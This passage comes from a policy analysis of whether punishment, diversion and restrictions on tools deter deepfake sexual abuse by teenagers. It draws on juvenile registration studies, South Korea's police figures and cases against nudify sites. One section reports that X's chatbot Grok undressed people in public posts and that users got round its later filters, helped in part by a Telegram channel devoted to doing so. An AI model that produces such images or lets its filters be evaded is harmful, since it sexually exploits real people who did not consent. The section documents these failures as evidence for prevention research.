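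Letourneau, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2010), in *Do sex offender registration and notification requirements deter juvenile sex crimes?*, found no deterrent effect in records from 1991 to 2004 once they included 16-year-olds whose cases had moved to adult court. First-time sex cases in the juvenile figures fell after 1995, but first-time robberies, which don't require registration, fell in much the same way. Both fell because another 1995 law moved 16-year-old defendants out of juvenile court. A study of deepfake laws could easily mistake a similar change for deterrence if a legislature raised the penalty and changed which courts hear such cases at the same time.

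*No Baby in this Bathwater* (Letourneau, 2020) summarises later studies in Idaho, Utah, Virginia, Maryland and Oregon, which also found no effect of registration on juvenile sex crimes. Adults may have responded differently. *Questioning the effectiveness of sex offender registries* (2010), a summary from the Medical University of South Carolina, where Letourneau then worked, reports that registration prevented two or three first-time adult sex crimes a month in the state. If both results are right, the same threat deterred some adults but no measurable number of children, so a penalty's effect on adults may not predict its effect on teenagers.

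Meanwhile, prosecutors became less willing to pursue children. After registration began, the odds that a prosecutor would go ahead with a juvenile sex charge fell by 41%, according to Lobanov-Rostovsky, in *Registration and Notification of Juveniles Who Commit Sexual Offenses*, a review for the US Justice Department. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the fall in the chance itself depends on where it started:

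| Chance of prosecution before | Chance after a 41% fall in odds | Rise in severity needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 56% |
| 50% | 37% | 35% |
| 80% | 70% | 14% |

Lifelong public registration is probably more than 56% worse than an ordinary juvenile sentence, so the expected legal penalty may have risen even though fewer children faced one. The extra threat did not measurably deter children, so the main result was that more children reported for sex offences faced no legal response.

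Registration may not explain all of the 41% fall. Prosecutions for assault also fell, by 22%, though those for robbery did not fall significantly. If both percentages refer to odds, and sex cases would otherwise have followed the same trend as assault cases, registration would account for a fall of only about 24%. The children whose cases prosecutors dropped were mostly younger and had fewer earlier offences, as one would expect if prosecutors were trying to protect them from the register, but nobody asked the prosecutors for their reasons.

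Plea bargains also changed, and the comparison is cleaner here. *Sex Offender Registration and Notification Policy Increases Juvenile Plea Bargains* (2012), from the same group, examined 19,215 boys charged with sex offences, assault or robbery. Pleas to a lesser or non-sexual charge became significantly more common in sex cases, but the change in assault and robbery cases was much smaller or not significant. According to the MUSC summary, the rate of pleas to non-sexual offences more than doubled. However, Freeman, Sandler and Socia (2009) found in *Time-Series Analysis on the Impact of Sex Offender Registration and Community Notification* that such laws had no effect on plea bargaining. A rule without exceptions, like South Carolina's, may give prosecutors more reason to avoid applying it.

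A boy who pleads to a lesser charge can lose access to the treatment he needs. Lobanov-Rostovsky describes a study of 299 juvenile sex cases in urban Michigan. Many boys there no longer qualified for treatment after prosecutors reduced their charges, because the county funded it only for sex offenders.

Registration may also harm the children on the register. In Letourneau's survey of 256 young people in treatment, 6.8% of those on a register (about five people) had attempted suicide in the past month, compared with 1.7% of the others (about three). After adjustment for other differences, those on a register had 3.6 times the odds of an attempt, but this estimate is very uncertain because the data were compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to odds 16 times as high.

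A CSAM charge for a deepfake does not always lead to sex offender registration. The federal standard for registering juveniles covers only certain violent sexual offences by children aged 14 and over, although states can go further. Where a juvenile judge can order probation, as in Lancaster, prosecutors have less reason to avoid a conviction. The South Carolina results apply most directly to automatic penalties, such as Louisiana's five-year minimum.

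### Why police may want a felony

A serious charge can also make punishment more certain. Specialist police teams for child sexual abuse took both the Lancaster and Edmonton cases. In Lancaster, the attorney general's Child Predator Section prosecuted, and a search of Discord's records revealed hundreds of images. A school could not have obtained those records, and police handling a low-level harassment complaint might not have sought them.

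The legal category also determines who has to report. The Texas teenager is 16 and faces three felony allegations, according to WBAP's *Parker County Teen Accused Of Using AI To Create Nude Images* (2026). TikTok's tip about him reached the police because US law requires platforms to report CSAM. If legislators reclassified all such images by children as bullying, platforms would not have to report them, and teachers would have no duty to do so under the Pennsylvania bill.

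Whether an altered photograph leads to a charge can depend on how it was altered. In Knightdale, North Carolina, a teenager faces several charges of sexual exploitation over AI images of girls. One mother told Littlehales (2026), in *Parents*, that he had also altered her daughter's photograph, but not in a way that led to a charge.

This is a good argument for giving police serious powers to investigate, but a weaker one for severe punishment. Most statutes combine the two only because legislatures attach both to the same offence. In Lancaster, the police investigated a felony and the judge ordered community service. A legislature could write that combination into law. Parents and schools would then know, before calling the police, that a first conviction need not ruin a boy's life.

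### Does a court appearance prevent the next offence?

If police identify a boy and he admits what he did, sending him to court could deter him from doing it again, but it could also give him a record, take him out of lessons and introduce him to more experienced offenders. The alternative is diversion, which means handling his case outside formal court processing. *Expanding treatment pathways for sexually abusive behaviour in young people* distinguishes informal diversion, in which police only caution a child, from formal diversion, in which the child takes part in treatment and may avoid prosecution.

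Comparing boys who went to court with boys who didn't is misleading, because prosecutors send the worst cases to court. In 2010, Anthony Petrosino and colleagues published a review that largely avoided this problem. It combined 29 trials in which researchers or officials assigned about 7,300 young people, at random or nearly so, to court or to something else. Court processing did not reduce later offending and on average made it slightly worse.

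Not every review agrees. *Police‐initiated diversion for youth to prevent future delinquent behavior* describes an analysis of 45 studies by Wilson and Hoge, in which diverted young people reoffended less on average. The benefit was slightly larger when diversion came before any charge, but the studies with stronger designs found no benefit. Together, the two reviews provide little evidence that court prevents reoffending and only modest evidence that it causes reoffending.

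The Crossroads study, which Elizabeth Cauffman and colleagues published in 2021, followed more than 1,200 boys in three parts of the United States for five years after their first arrest. Their offences were moderately serious, so similar boys could be sent to court or dealt with informally. Those sent to court were later more likely to be arrested again and to spend time in custody, reported more violence, and were less likely to finish school. The researchers adjusted for many differences between the groups, but prosecutors may have noticed things about a boy that the questionnaires missed. Boys on probation also have more contact with officials who can catch them, which could explain some of the extra arrests but not the self-reported violence.

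The content of a diversion programme seems to matter more than the diversion itself. *Examining the effectiveness of Gateway* describes a 2012 analysis of 28 studies, with 19,301 young people, that compared five kinds of programme. Only family treatment clearly reduced reoffending, with odds 43% lower. If 40 in 100 boys would otherwise have reoffended, about 28 would do so after family treatment.

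Most boys in these studies had stolen, fought or damaged things, and none of the studies was about deepfakes. Reoffending is low for sexual offences. Lobanov-Rostovsky cites three reviews that put it at 7% to 13% over about five years. Michael Caldwell's 2016 review of 106 studies found a lower average of about 5%, and under 3% in the more recent studies. At 5%, a court order that halved reoffending would stop only two or three of every 100 boys from reoffending.

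Those figures cover only detected offences, and a private deepfake is much harder to detect than most sexual offences against a child. If authorities learned of only one repeat offender in five, a recorded rate of 5% would mean that about 25% had reoffended. Few of these boys return to court for a sexual offence, but more of them may reoffend.

Caldwell's earlier study also found that young people held for a sexual offence were not clearly more likely than other young offenders to commit one later. He followed 2,029 young people after their release from secure custody. Within five years, 6.8% of those held for a sexual offence had committed another, compared with 5.7% of those held for something else, a difference that chance could explain. Because the second group was much larger, it accounted for about 101 of the 118 people who committed a new sexual offence. Two smaller studies in Lobanov-Rostovsky's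 review found that sexual offenders were significantly more likely to commit a later sexual offence, so the question remains open. But a policy that concentrated on boys with a previous sexual offence would have missed most of the people in Caldwell's sample who committed a new one.

### Laws written with first offenders in mind

A few states have tried to keep the offence but lighten the response for some offenders. Mithani describes three versions.

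| State and subject of the law | Who gets the lighter response | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina: AI-made CSAM | Minors with no related record | Family court, with counselling recommended |
| Florida: intimate images used to harass | First offenders who don't profit | A misdemeanour charge; a felony next time |
| Massachusetts: deepfakes and sexting | Adolescents | An education programme on the law and the effects of sexting |

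South Carolina's version best fits the evidence. Police still investigate CSAM, but a first offender knows he will go to family court and probably to counselling. Children in the state once faced lifelong registration without exceptions.

Florida's lighter tier depends on the offender's record and motive, so an adult who has harassed dozens of women but has no conviction could apparently qualify for the same misdemeanour as a boy with one victim. The tier's advantage is that it clearly warns first offenders that their next charge will be a felony. In Italy, facing a specific penalty for their next crime did deter former prisoners, though they were much older than these boys.

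The Massachusetts programme is the least demanding for the boy, so it should discourage the fewest people from reporting him. Whether it prevents further abuse depends on what he does there. A class about sexting mostly covers the risks of sending pictures of oneself, but a boy who has faked a picture of someone else needs to learn how it affects her.

Pennsylvania has taken a different approach. Since 20 December 2024, possessing or sharing AI-made CSAM has been a felony there, but sharing a fake sexual picture of a minor to harass or alarm someone can be a misdemeanour. Prosecutors can therefore choose a lighter charge instead of dropping the case. The law has no criteria for this choice, so two boys who did the same thing in different counties may face very different charges.

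That discretion worries Hawthorne, who argues that discretionary charges fall more heavily on Black, brown and LGBTQ+ young people. *Sex offender registration and notification act with adolescents* reports that minority youth, including LGBTQ youth, are over-represented in the juvenile legal system. Nobody has published figures for deepfake cases, and the pattern may vary. In Letourneau's survey, children on a register were more likely to be white than unregistered children in treatment. A rule like South Carolina's gives prosecutors less discretion once a case exists, but schools still decide which boys to report. States could find out whether pupils are treated equally by recording every incident a school learns of, including those it handles alone, together with the pupil's race and the outcome.

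Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) recommends that states put behavioural interventions ahead of punishment in these cases. Research on diversion supports this approach for most first offenders, but it gives less guidance on boys like the two in Lancaster, who had 60 victims and opened new accounts to keep going.

### What victims lose when nothing seems to happen

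The judge opened the Lancaster hearing to pupils and parents, although juvenile cases are normally private, and more than 100 came. One young woman had needed trauma therapy to walk around her neighbourhood. Another said that one of the boys had comforted girls about the images before they learned he had helped make them. 2 News' *AI Abuse Images Pennsylvania School* (2026) reports that many of the victims asked for the toughest sentence.

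A private caution would have given the victims no official finding that someone had wronged them, no chance to speak, no money for counselling and no order to keep the boys away. Letourneau similarly argues that when prosecutors in South Carolina dropped cases or reduced charges, they signalled to victims that the offence was not serious enough to convict anyone.

Victims are also less safe if the boy stays in their classes as though nothing had happened. At Westfield High School in New Jersey in 2023, a mother complained that the school had not protected the girls, because the boy who made the images was still there, according to Fox News' *New Jersey student reportedly subject of AI-generated nude photos speaks out*. The girls may leave if he stays. One Lancaster victim said all her friends had changed schools.

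Girls notice how a school treats the first victim to come forward. In Almendralejo, a mother said that many had suffered in silence because they were afraid of being blamed. If reporting leads to no visible result, or to the expulsion of the girl who complained, fewer victims will report next time, and boys will be less likely to be caught. A diversion scheme that victims see as letting boys off could therefore weaken deterrence, even if it worked well for every boy who took part.

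Diversion can still carry consequences, because the agreement could include nearly everything the Lancaster judge ordered: community service, payment for counselling, and no contact with the victims. It could also require the boy to hand over his devices, delete the images and list everyone he sent them to, which matters to victims who fear that the pictures will resurface. If he broke the agreement, the prosecutor could take him to court for the original offence. All this could happen within weeks of the first report, whereas the girls in Lancaster waited more than two years.

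An agreement reached in an office would still have less public weight than a judge's finding, and the boy's parents may be unable to pay what he agrees to. A meeting where the victim tells the boy what he did could replace part of the hearing, but only if she wants one. One of the young women in Lancaster told the judge how excruciating it was to bring up her feelings "again and again". At the least, the school or prosecutor should tell each victim what the boy has agreed to do and let her know when he has done it.

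## South Korea's crackdown since 2024

South Korea is the closest thing to a national test of whether punishment deters deepfake sexual abuse. In less than a year, police began a nationwide campaign, the National Assembly raised the penalties and detectives gained new powers to work undercover. Police have since caught far more people than before. It is much harder to tell whether fewer people offend, because police figures cover only the offences that people report or police discover.

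### What changed, and when

Until October 2024, making a sexual deepfake of an adult was a crime only if the maker meant to distribute it, and even those offenders often escaped punishment. The arrest rate for fake sexual material was 48% in 2023, and about half of those tried got suspended sentences, according to Gong (2024) in *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*. The legal researcher Kim reports in *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* that police suspended 38.2% of their deepfake investigations that year, compared with 10.9% for all digital sex crimes.

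The first in a series of deepfake cases at universities became public on 19 August 2024. Journalists and volunteers then found Telegram chat rooms, some with thousands of members, where men shared fake sexual images of women they knew. The authorities reacted within days.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2024 | Police begin a seven-month campaign against sexual deepfakes |
| 16 October 2024 | Making a sexual deepfake becomes a crime whatever the purpose, and the maximum sentence rises from five years to seven. Possessing or viewing one becomes a crime with a maximum of three years |
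| 1 November 2024 | Police begin a year-long campaign against all online sexual offences |
| June 2025 | Detectives may work undercover in cases with adult victims |
| 17 November 2025 | A second campaign against all online sexual offences begins |
| 1 November 2026 | A third campaign begins |

The new penalties matter most for images of adults. As in England and Wales, the new law changed less for a boy who targeted a classmate, because sexual images of under-18s already counted as CSAM. A police official pointed out in The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* that just buying or possessing such images carried at least a year in prison.

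### What the police recorded

Police publish separate figures for deepfakes and for all online sexual offences, which include CSAM and illegal filming. The two are easy to confuse. For example, the 3,557 arrests that police announced in November 2025 were for all online sexual offences, according to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). The journalist 김 (2026) reports the latest results in *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*.

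| Period | Deepfake offences | Teenagers among deepfake suspects | All online sexual offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180 reports, 48% arrest rate | 75.8% | – |
| January–July 2024 | 297 reports (1.4 a day) | 73.6% | – |
| 1 January–27 August 2024 | 1.85 reports a day | – | – |
| 28 August–25 September 2024 | 12.66 reports a day | 83.7% (since January) | – |
| 18–25 October 2024 | 2.86 reports a day | 81.2% (since January) | – |
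| 28 August–late November 2024 | 6.98 reports a day | 80.8% (since January) | – |
| Year to October 2024 | – | – | 3,270 recorded, 69.5% cleared, 2,406 people arrested |
| Year to October 2025 | 1,553 recorded | 61.8% | 4,413 recorded, 77.3% cleared, 3,557 people arrested |
| January–July 2026 | 419 people arrested | – | – |
| 17 November 2025–31 October 2026 | 1,168 recorded | 59.5% | 4,411 recorded, 74% cleared, 3,430 people arrested |

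The 74% in the last row is the 3,267 cases police cleared divided by the 4,411 they recorded. 김 gives no separate clearance rate for deepfakes. For the year before, Financial News reports a deepfake count that also includes fake images of minors. Police cleared 1,462 of those 1,827 cases, or 80%.

Even the figures for deepfakes alone don't always match. *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double* (Yoon, 2025) gives 318 accused people for 2024, but police had announced 573 suspects by the end of November that year, according to *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* (The Asia Business Daily). The figure of 419 arrests in early 2026 comes from *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* (ThreatCluster), a summary of a newspaper report. Those arrests average 60 a month, half the rate of the year to October 2025, but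 the two counts may use different definitions.

### Did offenders become more likely to be caught?

The clearance rate, the share of known cases that police solve, rose from 48% to 80%, an increase of two thirds. In Denmark, an increase of only 12% in the chance of solving a crime went with a large fall in offending. If the South Korean increase were real for every kind of offender, it should have had a noticeable effect.

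Some of the rise in the clearance rate probably reflects a change in the kind of case. 김 describes a man in his twenties who advertised on social media that he would turn photographs of people's acquaintances into sexual videos. Police arrested him and 112 of his customers. Police usually find customers through the seller's records, so they discover the offence and the suspect together, and each such case raises the rate. The law against possession and viewing allows many more cases of this kind.

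Undercover work has a similar effect, because an officer who joins a chat group usually opens a case against someone they have already found. Police ran 377 undercover operations in the first half of the latest campaign, 246% more than a year earlier. The journalist 장 (2026), in *성착취물 유포·시청 등 1506명 검거…위장수사 246% 늘었다*, attributes the increase to the June 2025 change. Police ran 879 undercover operations over the whole campaign, which led to 877 arrests.

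These arrests are real, and a man thinking of ordering a video has more to fear than he did in 2023. But a woman who finds a fake image of herself from an unknown account may have benefited much less than the rise from 48% to 80% suggests.

### Reports rose before the campaign began

Reports to police rose sevenfold, from 1.85 a day before the campaign to 12.66 in its first month, but they had already jumped in August, before it began. The 1.85 is an average over almost eight months. Police had received 812 reports that year by 25 September, 367 of them since the campaign began, so 445 came before it. Of those, 297 had arrived by the end of July, which leaves 148 between 1 and 27 August, or 5.5 a day.

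Reports had roughly quadrupled before the campaign started. Another 118 arrived in the five days from 26 to 30 August, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Rapid Increase in Deepfake Sexual Crimes*. Women had probably read about the chat rooms, checked whether they appeared in them and reported images that had existed for months. This is a more likely explanation for the increase than offenders becoming several times as active in a few weeks.

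The fall in reports that followed is just as hard to interpret. Daily reports dropped from 17.57 in the week of 7 September to 2.86 in late October, according to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024). Police said their arrests had slowed the crime, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. But reports would also have fallen once victims of older images had come forward and news coverage had declined.

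The new penalties can't explain most of the drop. Police received 152 reports between 26 September and 25 October, about five a day, so the number had already fallen far below its mid-September peak before the law took effect on 16 October. Some offenders may have stopped early because the Assembly passed the law on 26 September, but the average was already this low over the whole month starting that day.

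### Why the yearly counts can't settle it

The number of recorded offences is the true number multiplied by the share that victims report or police discover. Police counted 1,176 deepfake offences from January to October 2026, 26.6% fewer than the 1,603 in the same months of 2025, and attributed the fall partly to heavier penalties. (Both figures seem to use a wider definition than the 1,168 and 1,553 in the table, since they are larger despite covering shorter periods.) Suppose there were 10,000 offences in those months of 2025, so that police recorded 16% of them. The lower figure for 2026 could mean that offences fell to about 7,300 and police still recorded 16%, or that there were still 10,000 and police recorded less than 12%.

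The same problem applies to the earlier rise. The Korea Herald reported in November 2025 that police attributed it partly to AI tools becoming easier to use and partly to the wider law. Only watching a deepfake of an adult was not an offence in 2023, so it doesn't appear in that year's figures, but it could be counted in 2025.

Judging the crackdown also requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. In the first seven months of 2024, reports arrived at 2.8 times the 2023 rate. If that growth had continued, police would have received about 1,450 reports in 2025 and 4,100 in 2026. Compared with that trend, the crackdown appears to have achieved nothing in the year to October 2025, when 1,553 offences were recorded, but to have been an enormous success judging by the 2026 figures. The projection is too crude to rely on, but anyone who says the crackdown worked or failed is assuming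 some such trend.

Other online sexual offences offer a rough comparison. Between the last two campaigns, recorded deepfake offences fell by 25% and CSAM offences by 13%, while illegal filming rose by 30% and other illegal sexual videos by 66%. The total barely changed, so a general loss of interest among police or victims doesn't explain the fall in deepfake offences. This is the best evidence in the police figures that something specific to deepfakes changed, but the change could be that the public paid less attention to them after the panic of 2024. In the latest campaign, police also concentrated on people who run illegal sites, which may have changed the mix of cases.

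South Korea's media regulator received 23,109 deepfake sex videos for review in 2024, 15,808 in 2025 and 17,378 in the first eight months of 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). The monthly average rose by 65% between 2025 and 2026, while the police count was falling.

Both trends could be real. The regulator counts videos, and one prolific poster can account for hundreds. Many may show celebrities, who don't usually report each video to the police, and some of the people posting them may live abroad. The count also depends on how hard people look for videos to refer. Still, the regulator's figures are a good reason not to treat the 26.6% fall as a fall in abuse.

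### Certainty and severity changed together

Even if offending did fall, the police figures could not show which measure was responsible. The campaign raised the risk of capture only seven weeks before the law raised the penalties, and reports fluctuated too much in those weeks to separate the two effects. No region had the campaign without the new law. It is also unclear whether punishment became more severe in practice, because judges may still suspend about half of the sentences despite the higher maximum.

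Police may hold data that would help separate the effect of the penalties from that of the campaign. The October law mainly affected images of adults, while the campaign covered victims of all ages. If the penalties deterred people, offences against adults should have fallen more than offences against children. The comparison works best for October 2024 to June 2025, because after that undercover work also made offenders against adults easier to catch. Researchers would need the date of each offence as well as the date of the report, so that late reports of old images didn't distort the result.

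### What young suspects thought they were doing

Teenagers made up about 80% of deepfake suspects in the first months of the crackdown, but about 60% in the following two years. This doesn't show that the crackdown deterred teenagers more than adults, because the number of teenage suspects rose. The Korea Herald counts 463 in the first eleven months of 2024 and 895 in the year to October 2025. The teenage share fell because the number of adults arrested rose faster, and these adults probably included many of the buyers and viewers whom the new law covers. The share had also been lower before the crackdown, at 65.4% in 2021 and 61.2% in 2022, according to The Star's *Police* (2024). It hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, when recorded offences dropped.

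Many of these suspects may never have thought about a penalty. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in Seoul, told a forum in August 2026 that many had treated the images as entertainment to share with friends, and often said they hadn't realised it was a serious offence (The Korea Times, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). But police don't meet the boys whom the law deterred, and the suspects they do meet have an obvious reason to say they didn't know.

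In late 2024 the education ministry surveyed 2,145 secondary pupils. About 55% named pranks as a cause of deepfake abuse at school, which fits what Cho heard, but about nine in ten regarded it as a crime. Most pupils therefore seem to know it is illegal, at least after months of news about it. They are more likely to underestimate how serious it is, or to doubt that anyone will enforce the law, than to be unaware of the law. The survey asked pupils in general, not specifically those who had made images, so they were partly guessing at other people's motives.

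South Korea exempts children under 14 from criminal liability, and those aged 10 to 13 go to a juvenile court that can order measures such as probation. This age group made up 94 of the 573 suspects by the end of November 2024, or about one in six. In July 2026, police south of Seoul caught eight boys who had made and shared deepfakes of girls at the same middle school. 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026) reports that the four aged 14 or over went to prosecutors and the four younger ones to the juvenile court.

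This age limit could provide a better test than the national totals. If criminal liability deters boys, their offences should drop when they turn 14. Economists looked for a similar drop at 18 in Florida. A single year has too few suspects near their 14th birthday for a reliable answer, so researchers would have to combine several years. They would also have to check that police record offences by 13-year-olds as carefully as those by 14-year-olds.

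### Records held abroad

Many of the companies whose records could identify an anonymous poster are foreign. According to figures presented at the August 2026 forum, South Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to about 15,466, or 58%.

Even when a company answers a police request, its records may not identify anyone, because the account could be under a false name. Some investigations also need records from more than one company, such as a messaging app and then an email provider. If each company answers 58% of requests and the answers are independent, police get both sets of records only about 34% of the time. Longer prison sentences don't solve this problem, and neither does a larger police team if the company refuses.

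Cho wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, an international cybercrime treaty that makes it easier for police to obtain evidence from other countries. The Council of Europe formally invited South Korea in 2023, but it has not joined. Cho and his colleagues also want liaison offices in the countries where the large platforms are based. The 58% is an average for all requests, so a few uncooperative services could account for most of the failures. In that case, a treaty would help only if those services' home countries belonged to it.

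Police have had some success despite these obstacles. They say they can trace people on Telegram with other techniques. Tips from foreign organisations, including the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, led to 165 investigations and 70 arrests between March and October 2026. Those cases involved child sexual abuse material, however, so such tips are less help to women over 18.

### What a yearly victim survey would add

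An annual survey that used the same questions and a representative sample would count offences whether or not anyone reported them to police. Researchers could ask respondents whether someone had made a sexual deepfake of them in the past 12 months, whom they told, whether they knew who did it and what happened to the offender. If the police count fell while the share of respondents who had been victims stayed the same, that would mean fewer victims were reporting or police were finding fewer cases. A fall in both would be much stronger evidence that offending had declined.

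Other official figures can't replace such a survey because they too depend on people coming forward. ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* reports that about 800 pupils told the authorities about deepfakes of themselves in 2024, and that experts thought the true scale was far bigger. Jung (2026) reports in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* that 3,052 people aged 19 or under sought help from the national support centre in 2025, up from 111 in 2018. Those figures cover all digital sex crimes. Part of the growth must also come from more people knowing that the centre exists, since 2018 was its first year of data.

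The survey would also show how likely offenders are to be caught. If it found, to use an invented figure, that 1% of the country's roughly 2.6 million secondary pupils were victims in a year, there would be 26,000 victims. Police recorded 1,827 deepfake offences in the year to October 2025, which would cover only 7% of those victims even if each offence involved a different pupil. With a clearance rate of 80%, police would have identified a suspect for fewer than 6% of the victims.

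Reliable yearly comparisons need large samples. If 4% of pupils were victims in one year and 3% the next, researchers would need about 5,300 pupils in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the share fell from 1% to 0.75%, they would need about 22,000. Samples that large are realistic in South Korea, where the education ministry already surveys most pupils about school violence every year and could include the same few questions about deepfakes each time.

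Kim describes children who try to report a deepfake to the police, learn that officers will normally notify their parents, and give up. A survey could measure how many victims stay silent for this reason, but pupils would have to answer anonymously, without their parents seeing the results. If many stay silent, changing the notification rule might raise offenders' risk of being caught more cheaply than another campaign.

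Even a good survey would miss images that the victim never learns about, so it should also ask pupils whether they have made or shared any. A survey also can't recover the missing figures from before August 2024, so South Korea can no longer measure the full effect of its first crackdown. It could still measure what happens under the campaign that began in November 2026.

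## Restricting the tools and sites

Governments and companies can make deepfake sexual abuse harder to commit, instead of threatening users, so that a boy gives up whether or not he has thought about being caught. Criminologists call this situational prevention, and a steering lock on a car is a familiar example.

In the deterrence model, an obstacle works much as guilt does. If finding and using a tool takes the boy e points of effort, he makes the image only if his benefit exceeds e + p × (c + s). A few points of effort can therefore stop him when it would otherwise take a huge penalty. The effort comes before he gets the image, so it works even on someone who ignores distant consequences.

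The weakness of this approach is displacement: when one tool or site is closed, offenders can move to another tool, site or method. If a tool accounts for a share m of all use, and a fraction d of that use moves elsewhere when it closes, total use falls by m × (1 − d). Closing a site with 20% of all use reduces the total by 10% if half of that use moves elsewhere, and by nothing if all of it does.

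### Where an image can be stopped

A nudify app depends on many companies besides its owner. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology that play five roles in deepfake sexual abuse. The last column gives an example of what someone could do at each point.

| Role | Technologies | Possible restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training data, AI models, the apps and websites that run them | Make the model refuse to undress people |
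| Distribution | Sites and chat services where people post images | Remove the images or close the site |
| Discovery | Online communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | Reject the app or its adverts |
| Infrastructure | Sites for sharing models and code; hosting, domain and login services | End the service |
| Money | Payment processors | Refuse the payments |

A few companies control some of these points. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify websites in which Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and Google provided a simple login for 53. They also cite a 2026 count by the Tech Transparency Project, which found 55 apps that could undress women in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million. The download count doesn't show how many people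 used the apps to undress someone in a photograph, but earnings of about 17 cents per download suggest that the business needs huge numbers of casual users. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

Search engines can keep listing a site's pages after the site has been removed. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, the search engine still listed pages on domains that had been removed.

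Restricting the model itself can prevent an image from being made in the first place. An undressing app from 2019 couldn't produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. But researchers have found that some models can produce CSAM even after their developers filtered the training data.

### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs on the site. Grok posted the results publicly, so it both made and distributed them. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour over a 24-hour period in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

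On 9 January, X limited the chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers, but reporters found that free users could still use the same model through Grok's website and app. Five days later, the company announced technical measures to stop anyone from using the Grok account to put real people in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images where they are illegal, according to DW.

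These limits also failed to block all such images. TechSpot describes tests by The Verge in which free accounts in the UK could still be used to undress real women. Euronews (2026) reported that the non-profit AI Forensics also found Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals. Neither finding shows how far the hourly total fell, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Some of the activity moved from one point of access to another within the same company. Determined users could also get help from a Telegram channel, with thousands of members, devoted to getting round Grok's filters. A casual user who had only typed a reply under a photograph would have had to look for such a channel.

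*Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), argues that even basic safeguards can be effective, since rival image generators that had them were far less visibly abused at scale. The comparison is some evidence for this, but Grok posted its images in public while the others mostly return them privately, so abuse of the others would be harder to see. CIR also found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial share of the abuse on X, so suspending their accounts might have removed many images without affecting ordinary users.

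### Closing a site, deleting the models

MrDeepfakes was the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, with more than 650,000 users, a forum for technical help and a market for commissioned videos. Campaigners had tried for years to close it, but it shut down only in May 2025, without a court order, after an unnamed company permanently withdrew a critical service and the site lost data.

The closure ended activity on that site, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many of its users stopped. Medeiros and colleagues cite earlier research which found that removing such material from one platform merely shifts it to others. MrDeepfakes itself grew out of a ban in February 2018, when Reddit closed a deepfake forum with over 90,000 subscribers and many of them moved to MrDeepfakes. The site's later growth shows that a community can survive the closure of its forum, but it doesn't prove that the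 ban backfired, because the software also became much easier to use in those seven years.

Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, took a narrower step in spring 2025 by banning models built to reproduce a real person's likeness. According to Ding and colleagues, users saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to another hosting site. An earlier study found almost 35,000 deepfake models across such sites. If most of those were on Civitai, about one in seven reappeared on the second site, though others may have moved in ways nobody counted.

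On 4chan, posts mentioning models and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025. Medeiros and colleagues think this may be displacement from Civitai, but their data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with a month before it. The ban did inconvenience some people. One user complained in July that members now had to make their own celebrity models, and that he couldn't find any for two women he named. Making a model takes extra time for people who know how, and people who don't may give up.

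### Lawsuits against nudify services

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of a group of nudify sites. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). By June 2025, ten sites had shut down. One company, which had allegedly run two of them, accepted a permanent ban on operating such sites and agreed to pay $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Chiu later told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that 11 sites had closed, "at least in California".

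Traffic to the remaining sites did not fall. Ten of the top sites that Indicator tracks received over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One well-known site had 1.98 million, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. These increases are consistent with users moving from the closed sites to those still open, but they could also reflect growing demand.

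A year later, the ten most-visited sites drew more than 38 million visits in a month, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The two lists may contain different sites, so the rise from 10 million may overstate the market's growth. Compared with the sites Chiu sued, which averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, the newer figure shows little change. Neither comparison suggests that the lawsuits shrank the market.

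Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, issued a formal warning to a company based in Britain in September 2025. By late November the company had withdrawn its nudify services from Australia, where they had been getting about 100,000 visits a month. This was a quick success against a supplier in a country with working courts. The drop in visits doesn't show how many Australians switched to a competitor, and people in other countries could still use the services.

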